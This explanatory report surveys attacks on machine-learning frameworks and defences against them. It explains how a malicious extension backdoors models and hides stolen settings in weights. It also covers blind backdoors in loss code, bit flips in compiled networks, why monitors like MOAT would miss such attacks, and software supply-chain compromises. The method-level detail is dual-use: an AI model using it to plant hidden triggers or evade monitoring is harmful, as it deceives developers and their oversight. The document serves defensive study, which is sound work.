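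Most of the measurements come from a Python simulation. Rahaman and colleagues also ran the attack inside ONNX Runtime and got the same success rates as in a matching Python run. This confirms that the attack works in the real framework, but the two results are not independent because both runs used the same starting model, data and random seed.

### Other uses of the same access

AiSPY can also steal a company's training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, which may have taken weeks of computing to find. At the end of training, it encodes them as 14 bits and spreads each bit over 1,024 weights, changing no weight by more than 0.0000005. An accomplice who knows the secret seed can download the published model and add up the changes to recover the bits. This method recovered every bit correctly in all 57 test runs. AiSPY never opens a network connection because the developer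 publishes the stolen data along with the model. If the developer signs the model before publishing it, the signature also covers the hidden settings.

Another variant adds random noise to the gradients late in training. Rahaman and colleagues designed it to lower the model's accuracy by one to three percentage points, a loss that the model's owner would probably blame on poor settings. As with Grosse and colleagues' attack on the initial weights, the symptoms do not suggest that the framework was tampered with.

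What an extension can do depends on the framework. In PyTorch, code in the same process has to attach itself to particular layers or arrays, through documented functions called hooks, to see their gradients. Registering as a backend does not give an extension access to all gradients. A TensorRT plugin works only on finished models, so it can distort predictions but cannot plant a backdoor during training. In every case, the victim must first install the extension.

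### Scanners without a rule and graphs without a reference

Rahaman and colleagues examined AiSPY's files with five malware scanners, including ClamAV (about 3.6 million signatures) and YARA (12,549 rules). None identified the files as malicious, though some reported traits that harmless software shares, such as a common packaging method or the ability to create processes. The researchers acknowledge that none of the rule sets they surveyed covers malicious framework extensions, so the test shows a gap in the rules. They have also published AiSPY's source code, which should make it easy to write a rule for this version.

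Rahaman and colleagues argue that a defender cannot compare the graph that the framework executes with a known good one, because no such reference exists. ONNX Runtime merges neighbouring operations, precomputes constants and rewrites parts of the graph for the hardware. The resulting graph depends on the model, the versions of the framework and its extensions, the optimisation level and the processor, and nobody publishes the correct graph for each combination. A malicious operation inside a merged one also looks like a normal product of optimisation.

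This argument is strong for someone who downloads a framework and runs it on their own hardware. It is weaker for a company with a hundred identical servers, which could record the graph on a clean machine and compare the others with it. The company would have to compare the graphs during training, because the backdoor in the exported model is in the values of the weights. The exported ResNet-18 model had 49 operations and a file size of 42.65 MB with or without the attack.

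### Code that the framework writes itself

The developer's signed list also leaves out the small programs, called kernels, that a framework compiles on the user's machine. PyTorch's compiler, for example, can combine several operations into one kernel for the graphics card and array sizes in use. It saves the kernel in a cache folder so the next start is faster.

The cache normally belongs to the user who runs the program, so an intruder with that user's permissions can write to it. Compilers typically label each cached kernel with a hash of its inputs, such as the source code, settings and software versions. The framework uses this label to find the right kernel for a request. Because the hash does not cover the compiled kernel itself, the label still matches if an intruder replaces the kernel's bytes.

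An organisation can delete the cache and recompile everything at each start, which takes time. It can also compile the kernels in advance on a trusted machine, sign them with the rest of the installation and make the folder read-only. Letting the framework sign its own kernels would help less, because the private key would have to be available on the same machine, and malware with the same rights as the framework could use it.

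A compiler can change a model's behaviour even if nobody has altered its files. Rahaman and colleagues cite Simin Chen and others (2026), who showed that rounding differences introduced by a compiler can turn a harmless model into a backdoored one. Computers round floating-point numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the 1 disappears in rounding. If the compiler subtracts the large numbers first, the answer is 1. In such an attack, the compiler, the framework and the model file can all match their signatures, and the backdoor appears only in the compiled version.

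### A single bit of machine code

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. Repeatedly reading one row of memory can disturb the charges in the next row and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program without special rights change memory that belongs to another program on the same machine.

In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues flipped every bit of machine code in 13 compiled neural networks, one at a time. For an average of 2.88% of the bits, a single flip reduced the network's accuracy to that of random guessing. Each network had between 11,588 and 45,369 such bits. About 80% of them, when flipped, made the network give the same answer to most inputs, which could suit an attacker who wants a particular result. Attacks on the weights often need more than 20 flips to do comparable damage.

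Flipping a single bit can make a function end early. For example, the byte 10001001 begins an instruction that copies a value. If its second bit flips, the byte becomes 11001001, a complete instruction that closes the current function's stack frame. The processor then reads the next byte as "return", and the function ends. In the network's last layer, this could leave the output full of zeros. If the developer had put a checksum comparison later in the same function, the program would skip that too.

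Ordinary framework libraries have fewer weak points. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in OpenBLAS, a library that PyTorch can use for matrix arithmetic. Only 85 of these changes lowered the accuracy of an image classifier, and another 148 made the program crash or hang. But many models share the library, and *ObfusBFA* describes an earlier attack, FrameFlip, that disrupts all of them by flipping one bit.

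### BitShield's check of the calculation

Chen and colleagues' defence, BitShield, adds a check to the compiled network that depends on how the network reaches its answer. For every prediction, it calculates how strongly the last layer's weights would have to change to turn the answer into an equal guess among all classes. If $y$ is the list of probabilities that the network returns and $u$ is a list of equal probabilities, the check uses the gradient

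$$g = \frac{\partial D_{KL}(u, y)}{\partial w},$$

where $w$ stands for the last layer's weights and $D_{KL}$ measures the difference between the two lists. Adding up the absolute values in $g$ gives one number.

Before release, the developer records the smallest, average and largest values of this number on the training data, then extends the range at each end, by default by 30% of the distance from the average to that end. If the three values are 2, 5 and 10, BitShield accepts anything from 1.1 to 11.5. A number outside that range is a sign that something has changed the code or the weights.

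An attacker could flip bits in the check itself, so BitShield ties the check to a checksum of the program's code. The compiler scrambles some of the numbers the check needs by applying exclusive or with the correct checksum. At run time the program recalculates the checksum and uses it to unscramble them. For example, if the number is 1010 and the checksum is 0110, the program stores 1100, and applying 0110 again restores 1010. If a flipped bit has changed the checksum to 0111, the result is 1011, and this error spreads through the calculation and will probably push the final number outside the range. As with Chang and Atallah's guards, an attacker cannot avoid this by reversing one yes-or-no decision. BitShield also compares checksums directly before each layer and stops the program early if they differ, unless the attacker has disabled these comparisons.

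Chen and colleagues tested BitShield on ten networks against simulated attackers who knew exactly how it worked. An attack succeeded if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without a crash or an alarm.

| Attack | Success without BitShield | Success with BitShield |
|---|---|---|
| On code, with as much damage as possible | 100% | 0% |
| On code, with as little damage as possible | 100% | 0% |
| On weights | 96.2% | 7.5% |

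The reported mitigation rate of 97.51% is the average of the last column. An attacker who put more effort into avoiding the weights that affect the check succeeded 15.3% of the time. The networks ran 2.47% slower on average, but the one trained on ImageNet, whose last layer is much larger, ran 8.22% slower. With the default range, BitShield raised no false alarms on the two networks' normal test images, but it flagged 1.32% of unrelated images given to one network and 0.01% of those given to the other.

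The memory faults were also simulated, using data from a survey of 40 real memory modules. In 47% of the attempts on code, the attacker found no usable bit, because Rowhammer can flip only certain positions in a given module. An intruder who can write any bytes into memory, like the one in Costales and colleagues' scenario, is not limited in this way. BitShield's success rate therefore applies to Rowhammer and is weak evidence of how it would perform against malware with administrator rights. With BitShield, the software that uses the prediction also has to make the final comparison with the accepted range, so the developer has to protect that software as well.

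### Obfuscation that hides positions

ObfusBFA comes closer than the earlier experiments to testing obfuscation against tampering with framework code. An attacker must know exactly where a useful bit is to flip it, so Yan and colleagues insert random numbers of instructions that do nothing into the library, which moves everything after them. They do the same with a model by adding neurons with all-zero weights, or layers that return their input unchanged. An attacker who relies on the public version then hits the wrong bits, and most random flips do no harm.

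The tool first searches for the sensitive bits and inserts dummy operations in front of them, with a few more elsewhere. It then searches again, and if any sensitive bit is now in a position that was sensitive before, it starts over with new random choices.

Yan and colleagues also tested attackers who know the method but not the random choices. These attackers also flip the bits around each original position, hoping to hit the one that moved. The table gives one example of each kind of attack. For the two attacks on weights, it shows the worst adaptive result.

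| Attack | No defence | ObfusBFA | ObfusBFA, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| On code: remaining accuracy (normally 97.0%) | 33.9% | 97.0% | 97.0%, but more crashes |
| On weights: remaining accuracy (normally 84.4%) | 11.8% | 82.0% | 75.1% |
| On weights: success in forcing a chosen wrong answer | 99.8% | 10.4% | 22.9% |

Adaptive attacks on code did not lower accuracy in any tested setting, but they made more programs crash or time out. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants to interrupt a service. Attacks on weights remained a partial threat, lowering accuracy by up to about nine points.

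With the protection added, programs using the library ran between 13% faster and 5% slower, and the library files grew by less than 0.4%. The speed-ups presumably come from how the extra instructions happened to align the code in memory.

These results are better than those of most obfuscators in the earlier tests because ObfusBFA hides less. The attacker can read the public source and understand every function, but the source does not contain the random positions. Someone who can read the modified library avoids this obstacle by running the same search for sensitive bits on it. Yan and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker has no access to the modified copy, which is reasonable for a stranger who rents space on the same server but not for a device owner or for malware running under the victim's account. Their adaptive attacker also tries only one strategy, flipping more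 bits.

Yan and colleagues suggest replacing the library regularly, for instance every 10 minutes, in case someone reconstructs it. Building a new copy takes less than a second. They justify the interval by saying that a Rowhammer attack takes hours, but elsewhere they say flipping the bits takes dozens of seconds. The two figures may refer to different stages of the attack. Chen and colleagues needed about 17.5 hours to map the weak positions in a real memory module, but an attacker can do this in advance. The interval is safe only if finding the sensitive bits in the new copy takes longer than 10 minutes.

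Replacing a library frequently also conflicts with checking it against a signed list of files. A new library every 10 minutes produces 144 versions a day, none of which matches the hash that the framework's developer signed. A trusted build machine would have to sign each version, or the user would have to exempt the library from the check. Yan and colleagues load their library through `LD_PRELOAD`, which an intruder can also use to insert foreign code, so an administrator who blocks this setting also blocks this form of the defence.

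### Monitoring behaviour at run time

Watching what a program does is another way to detect an attack without comparing files. Two systems from 2026 monitor system calls to look for malicious model files.

MOAT, the system in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, has a list of permitted actions for each framework and each phase of a model's use. Loading a local file in PyTorch, for example, should not require a connection to a remote server. Each list has only 4 to 21 entries because models that use the same framework make similar requests. The researchers compiled the lists from 600 harmless models that they generated and about 1,000 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks in the main test. The paper gives the false alarm rate across 77,974 real models as zero in one place and "close-to-zero" in another.

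*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which looks for known harmful behaviour. It traces each system call back to the model operation that caused it and compares the sequence with 195 patterns, such as reading a private key and then sending data to an outside address. In a test with 252 harmless and 84 malicious files, ModelShield raised no false alarms but caught only 47 of the malicious files. It caught five more after Ali and Case installed missing packages. Another 23 did nothing harmful when run; some, for example, just printed a message. DynaHug, an older behavioural monitor, flagged all 336 files in the same test, including the 252 harmless ones. ModelShield also scanned 145,000 public models and found 41 malicious ones. One of these, which gave its author remote control of the victim's computer, had already been downloaded 108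 times.

Neither paper tested AiSPY, and both systems would probably miss it. AiSPY changes numbers in memory, and matrix operations make no system calls, which the MOAT paper gives as a reason for its low overhead. AiSPY also avoids opening network connections or starting programs because monitors look for those actions. Loading the extension requires opening a file, but MOAT starts recording only after it has imported the framework. Both papers also assume that nobody has tampered with the framework, and the MOAT paper explicitly excludes attacks on a model's predictions.

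A monitor might detect the version of AiSPY designed to ruin a model completely, because it saves a list of the most important weights in a 200-byte file during training and uses the list later. A monitor that allowed no unexpected files during training could flag this, but MOAT's current implementation covers only loading and prediction. ModelShield would record the file operation, but a small file in an ordinary folder is unlikely to match any of its patterns.

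Rahaman and colleagues tried a monitor that works closer to the calculation, using summaries of each layer's output values and timing. It did no better than chance at telling attacked runs from clean ones (it scored 0.492, where guessing gives 0.5). They suggest rerunning a sample of training steps on a separate system and comparing the results, but have not built this.

Suppose such a system reruns a random 1% of steps, without the extension, and always detects a gradient that is five times too large. If AiSPY alters 200 batches, the chance that the sample misses all of them is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, so the defender would detect the backdoor attack about 87% of the time. The theft of training settings would be much harder to catch. AiSPY writes the settings into the weights once, at the end of training, so a 1% sample would usually miss that step. Even if the sample included it, the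 changes are so small that they could be mistaken for harmless rounding differences between two systems.

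## Malicious code that carries a valid signature

A company could sign an extension like AiSPY, and every signature check would then accept it. A signature shows who approved a file, but not that the signer read the code or that the code is safe. If an attacker can insert malicious code before the developer signs, the signature helps the attacker, because users and their tools will treat the file as genuine.

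There are four main places to do this.

| Where the code changes | What the attacker needs | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the source code | A reviewer's approval | Blind backdoors (an experiment) |
| Dependency | Control of a package that the software installs, or of its name | torchtriton, 2022 |
| Build machine | A way to run code while the release is being built | Ultralytics, 2024 |
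| Release credentials | An account or token that can publish | LiteLLM, March and October 2026 |

### LiteLLM in October 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that sends requests over the internet to many companies' language models. It does no neural-network arithmetic itself, so it is not a deep learning framework. But it can share a Python installation with PyTorch, and malware in one package can reach the others.

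*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to 27 May, five months earlier, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company soon noticed, removed the file and decided to revoke the key, but nobody revoked it.

On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool. The tool held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so the attacker gained full control of all the company's repositories. GitHub asks users to confirm their identity again before some sensitive actions, but not when they use this kind of token. The attacker then ran automated jobs that collected more tokens, including those of two engineers with maintainer rights.

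The attacker first tried to get a change approved in the repository that controls releases. Strict approval rules prevented this, so the attacker used the owner's token to override them. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the change made the pipeline take its source code from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen.

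Normally, an engineer had to start each release, and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish updates more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with a second engineer's. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, and believe that the attacker used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention.

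| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the restrictions and redirects the pipeline |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Docker images (ready-to-run copies of LiteLLM) appear |
| 11:53 | Someone deletes the records of the release run |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of it |
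| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the images |

The package was available on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the images for 2 hours and 34 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads, or roughly 470 a minute. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of victims is probably much lower. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials could access.

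*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the release added three files to the folder where Python keeps its packages. Two of them run whenever Python starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM. One leads to code that steals passwords, keys and tokens. The other starts a background program that downloads and runs new code from the attacker every hour.

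None of these accounts mentions a change to a machine learning framework. But an attacker who can run code in every Python process can also replace PyTorch's functions in memory or, with the necessary permissions, edit its files. The LiteLLM compromise therefore gave the attacker an opportunity to hijack PyTorch on any machine that ran both packages.

### What the checks would have reported

Obfuscating LiteLLM's code would not have hindered this attacker, who added files and one line of build settings without needing to understand how the library worked. But the attacker did use a simple form of obfuscation in one of the malicious files, which was mostly compressed, encoded text that Python unpacked and executed.

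LiteLLM had been telling users how to verify its Docker images. The release notes in *pypi litellm 1.87.3*, for example, give a command that compares an image's signature with one fixed public key. But LiteLLM states that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so that version would probably have passed such a check.

| Check | Probable result for version 1.107.0 |
|---|---|
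| Signature by LiteLLM's release pipeline | Valid |
| Installed files against the package's own list (`RECORD`) | All match, because the list includes the malicious files |
| Self-check by PyTorch in the same installation | No change found, and the malware has already started |
| Installed files against a list the user's organisation signed before the update | Three unknown files |
| Source archive against the public repository | An extra line of build settings |

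After an update, the organisation's own list helps only if somebody examines the changes before signing it again, or at least delays signing. If someone had signed a list for version 1.107.0 without looking at the files, the malware would have passed every later check.

Singh compared the source archive with the public repository file by file. The archive contained a line that copied an extra folder into the package, and no public commit included either the line or the folder. The version label in the repository also wrongly pointed to code marked as version 1.108.0. Randomised obfuscation would have made this comparison harder.

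### The March compromise

Attackers had already compromised LiteLLM in March. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* reports that they entered through Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Each time it ran, LiteLLM's build pipeline installed the newest version of Trivy without checking the download against a known hash. The attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, which ran inside the pipeline and sent them LiteLLM's credentials, including a token for uploading to PyPI.

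The attackers used the token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on 24 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) concluded from the initial evidence that they had bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded the files directly. Proulx (2026), who investigated for Boost Security, adds that the attackers used a hijacked GitHub account to close the public report of the attack.

LiteLLM (2026) told its users that PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes, but PyPI (2026) reports that it blocked them 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI operates the servers and did the blocking.

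Willison (2026) noticed that the March versions, which were uploaded directly, had no accompanying release on GitHub, and suggested checking for this to spot suspicious packages. That test would have been less useful in October, when the repository had a tag for version 1.107.0. Only a comparison of the contents revealed that the package did not come from the tagged code.

After March, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing, in which a project tells PyPI which automated workflow may publish its releases and PyPI gives that workflow a short-lived credential. The project therefore no longer has to store a permanent upload token that someone could steal. *Python Developer Tooling Handbook* notes that if this had been in place, a token stolen elsewhere could not have been used to upload the March packages. LiteLLM also moved its release process to a separate repository, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0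 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum.

The October attacker published a malicious package despite Trusted Publishing, because the compromised accounts could change the official workflow and start it. Some descriptions of the system overstated its protection. In *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, for example, Mozilla.ai wrote of its own use of Trusted Publishing that "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package". The new measures still made the attack harder. In March, one upload token was enough, whereas in October the attacker needed control of the whole GitHub organisation and took 11 days to get from the first token to the release.

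### Two attacks closer to machine learning frameworks

PyTorch offers nightly builds, which are untested versions compiled every day. In 2022, the Linux builds depended on torchtriton, a package that PyTorch kept on its own download server. The PyTorch team's incident report, *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain* (2022), explains that someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. The installation command searched both places and took the copy from PyPI. Anyone who installed a nightly build with that command between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. When a program imported it, the package could send files such as the user's SSH keys to the attacker. Stable releases of PyTorch were not affected.

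The attacker never touched PyTorch's code, so obfuscating that code would have made no difference. A runtime signature check could have stopped this attack. PyTorch had built the genuine torchtriton itself and could have included its hashes in a signed list, which the malicious files would not have matched. But the list would have needed to cover dependencies as well as PyTorch's own folder, and the check would have needed to finish before the import. PyTorch responded by renaming the dependency and reserving the new name on PyPI.

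The attack on Ultralytics in December 2024 was closer to what happened to LiteLLM. Ultralytics publishes the YOLO image-recognition models and a Python library, built on PyTorch, that trains and runs them. Seth Larson analysed the attack for PyPI in *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). The attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated GitHub workflow and planted malicious files in the build cache. The reviewed source code contained no malicious code, but the official pipeline published versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 with a cryptocurrency miner. A few days later, the attackers published versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 using an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

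Obfuscation would not have helped here either. If the pipeline had signed a list of the finished files, the first two versions would have passed a runtime check. The last two versions did not come from the pipeline, so they would have failed the check if users had required the pipeline's signature. Deleting the old token would have prevented these last two versions.

A project can also reduce its risk by depending on fewer outside packages. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, one of them the official package for Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using that package.

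### A backdoor in the reviewed source code

In all these attacks, the published files differed from the public source code or from the genuine dependency. If an attacker gets a change into the official source, there is no such difference. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that such a change would need to do very little.

They targeted the code that calculates the loss, the number that measures a model's errors during training. This code receives a batch of inputs $x$, the correct labels $y$ and the model. The malicious version makes a copy of the batch, adds a trigger to each input to give $x^*$, and replaces the labels with the attacker's choices $y^*$. It then returns a mixture of two losses:

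$$\ell = \alpha\,\ell(x, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x^*, y^*).$$

The training program reduces this number as usual, which trains the model on both tasks. The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data, the finished model or the training run. Unlike ordinary data poisoning, it requires no altered photographs in the dataset, so searching the stored data won't reveal the attack.

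The attacker cannot tune α by hand without seeing the training. The code therefore calculates it from the gradients of the two losses, $g_1$ and $g_2$, by choosing the α between 0 and 1 that makes

$$\|\alpha g_1 + (1-\alpha) g_2\|^2$$

as small as possible. Suppose $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (0, 2)$. The expression becomes $\alpha^2 + 4(1-\alpha)^2$, which is smallest at α = 0.8, and the combined gradient is (0.8, 0.4). Its product with each of the original gradients is 0.8, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses at the same rate. The model learns the backdoor without neglecting its normal task.

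Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built backdoors that responded to a single altered pixel in an image. They also made a model that judged film reviews rate any review mentioning a particular name as positive. In another experiment, a model that counted the people in a photograph identified them instead when the trigger was present. On inputs without a trigger, accuracy remained close to that of a model with no backdoor.

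They argue that such code could get past reviewers because popular machine learning libraries already contain complicated loss calculations for many tasks and accept contributions from large numbers of people. The code would also pass a test that only checks that it runs and that the loss falls. The argument is plausible, but they did not submit the code to a real project, so nobody knows how often reviewers would miss it. The attack needs extra calculations for each batch it alters, and someone who measures training speed might notice the delay.

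Neither protection would expose this backdoor. The developer would sign the release in good faith, and a runtime check would confirm that every file matched the signed release. Obfuscating the library would make the malicious lines harder for users to find. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose recording the computational graph during a trusted training run and comparing later runs with it. This comparison requires a clean reference, which Rahaman and colleagues consider difficult to obtain for optimised graphs.

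### Signatures that nobody checks

A sound signature protects users only if their software checks it. Package managers are the programs that download and install software packages. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) tested whether 25 of them would detect a repository that had started adding malicious code to legitimate packages.

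Ryan put each package manager into an isolated Linux environment with a small sample project and sent its network traffic through a program that inserted malicious code into popular packages as they were downloaded. The attack succeeded if the sample project ran the code. The simulated attacker controlled every internet-facing server but did not have the private signing keys, so a package manager that verified signatures properly should have detected the change.

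Ryan ran the test with and without a lockfile, a file that records the exact versions of a project's dependencies and often their hashes. All commands used their default settings.

| Comparing downloads with known hashes | Package managers |
|---|---|
| Always | 2 (Go and vcpkg) |
| If the project has a lockfile | 9, including uv, Poetry and npm |
| With a lockfile and extra steps | 5, including pip and Conda |
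| Not with a lockfile, or no lockfile available | 9, including Maven and R |

The results for signatures were worse. Sixteen of the 25 package managers had some form of signature available, but only Go checked it by default. Six could check signatures if the user configured them to, and nine had missing or incomplete verification code, including pip, uv and Poetry, which people use to install Python frameworks. The remaining nine of the 25, including Conda, had no signatures to check.

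The results depend on how Ryan configured each tool, and a careful organisation can do better. With pip, for example, it can list the expected hashes and make the installer reject any package that doesn't match. But the default settings matter because many people never change them.

These results also show a limit of runtime signature checks. If an organisation installs PyTorch with pip and then signs a list of the installed files, the check confirms only that the files are still as pip delivered them. If a compromised server had altered the package on the way, the organisation would have signed the altered files.

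Ryan's test does not cover attacks like those on LiteLLM. PyPI delivered exactly the files that the attackers had uploaded, so even a package manager that compared every download with the right hash would have accepted them.

### Pinned hashes and waiting

A project that pins a dependency installs one exact version until someone changes the setting. If it also pins the hash, the installer rejects any other file with the same version number. Version pinning would have protected existing LiteLLM projects in both March and October by keeping them on the older version. Hash pinning would also have blocked the malicious torchtriton package for anyone who had recorded the hash of the genuine file.

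According to PyPI, between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installations did not pin a version. They took the newest release, so an attacker had to keep a malicious one online for only a couple of hours.

Pinning doesn't protect a user who updates while a malicious release is available. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes that the malicious files in the March attack were real uploads with valid hashes. An updating tool would have written those hashes into the lockfile as the expected values. If a version is pinned without a hash, an attacker can also sometimes add a malicious file to that old release. Willison reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which removes most of that risk.

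The handbook recommends waiting seven days before installing a new version. That would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, since PyPI blocked the March packages in less than three hours and the October package in less than two. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes by a week, unless someone makes an exception. It depends on other people installing or examining the package first, and it would do little against a blind backdoor, which could stay unnoticed for months.

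### Attestations

A PyPI attestation is a signed statement that links a file's hash to the repository and workflow that published it. The workflow signs it with a key that is valid for only a few minutes. Users can require that every new version come from the workflow they expect.

Such a rule would have exposed the March versions of LiteLLM and the last two malicious versions of Ultralytics, because the attackers uploaded all four without using the official workflow. It would have worked only if the projects had already been publishing attestations and users' tools had rejected files without them.

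The rule would not have exposed the first two Ultralytics versions, and probably not LiteLLM 1.107.0 either, because the official workflows published them and their attestations would have been true. An attestation that also named the source repository might have revealed the extra hyphen in Berri-AI, but only if a program compared the name with the real one, since people would easily miss the difference.

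After the attack, LiteLLM replaced the stored signing key for its Docker images, and in November it switched to short-lived keys like those used for attestations. Short-lived keys prevent an attacker from stealing the signing key and using it elsewhere, but they wouldn't stop a hijacked pipeline from signing another malicious image.

### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The entries may be file hashes or signatures. The operator arranges them in a tree of hashes, much like the one fs-verity builds for the blocks of a file, and publishes the top hash.

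To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator sends the neighbouring hash at each level. To check the first of eight entries, for example, the user combines its hash with that of the second, the result with the hash of the next pair, and that result with the hash of the remaining four. The final value must match the published one. A proof for a log of $n$ entries needs about $\log_2 n$ hashes, so 24 are enough for ten million entries. At 32 bytes each, they take up 768 bytes.

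Go checks downloads against a public log of package hashes, even when a project has no lockfile. If a compromised server sends one company an altered package, the package's hash will not match the log and the installation will fail. To deceive the company, the attacker would have to add the altered package's hash to the log, where the package's developer could see it.

No attack described here relied on sending different files to different people, so a log alone would not have stopped any of them. It could have shortened some, because a project can watch the log for releases that none of its developers remember making. LiteLLM's staff learned of the October release about 80 minutes after it appeared, and an automatic alert could have reached them within minutes. The log would also have kept its entry when someone deleted the pipeline's own records.

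### Reproducible builds

If a build is reproducible, outsiders who compile the public source code will notice any code that an attacker added on the build machine or took from a lookalike repository. Such a check would have exposed all the malicious LiteLLM and Ultralytics releases, including those that the official pipelines published.

Mozilla.ai recommends a simpler version, unpacking a Python package and comparing it with the labelled source code. This is enough to find extra Python files like those in LiteLLM 1.107.0. Compiled libraries have to be rebuilt for comparison, and a different compiler version can change the result. A framework such as PyTorch also has separate builds for different operating systems, Python versions and graphics hardware. It uses some Nvidia libraries that outsiders cannot rebuild because the source code is not public.

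Someone also has to compare the builds before users install the package. An organisation could hold new versions on an internal server until two independent builds match. If it compared them only the next day, the October attacker would already have stolen the credentials.

The table assumes that the projects published attestations, that users required them and that the builds were reproducible. "Until update" means that a pinned hash protects a project only while it keeps the older version.

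| Malicious code | Pinned hash | Attestation | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stops it until update | Missing | Differs |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Stops it until update | Probably valid | Differs |
| torchtriton, 2022 | Stops it | Missing | Differs |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Stops it until update | Valid | Differs |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Stops it until update | Missing | Differs |
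| Blind backdoor accepted into the source | Stops it until update | Valid | Matches |
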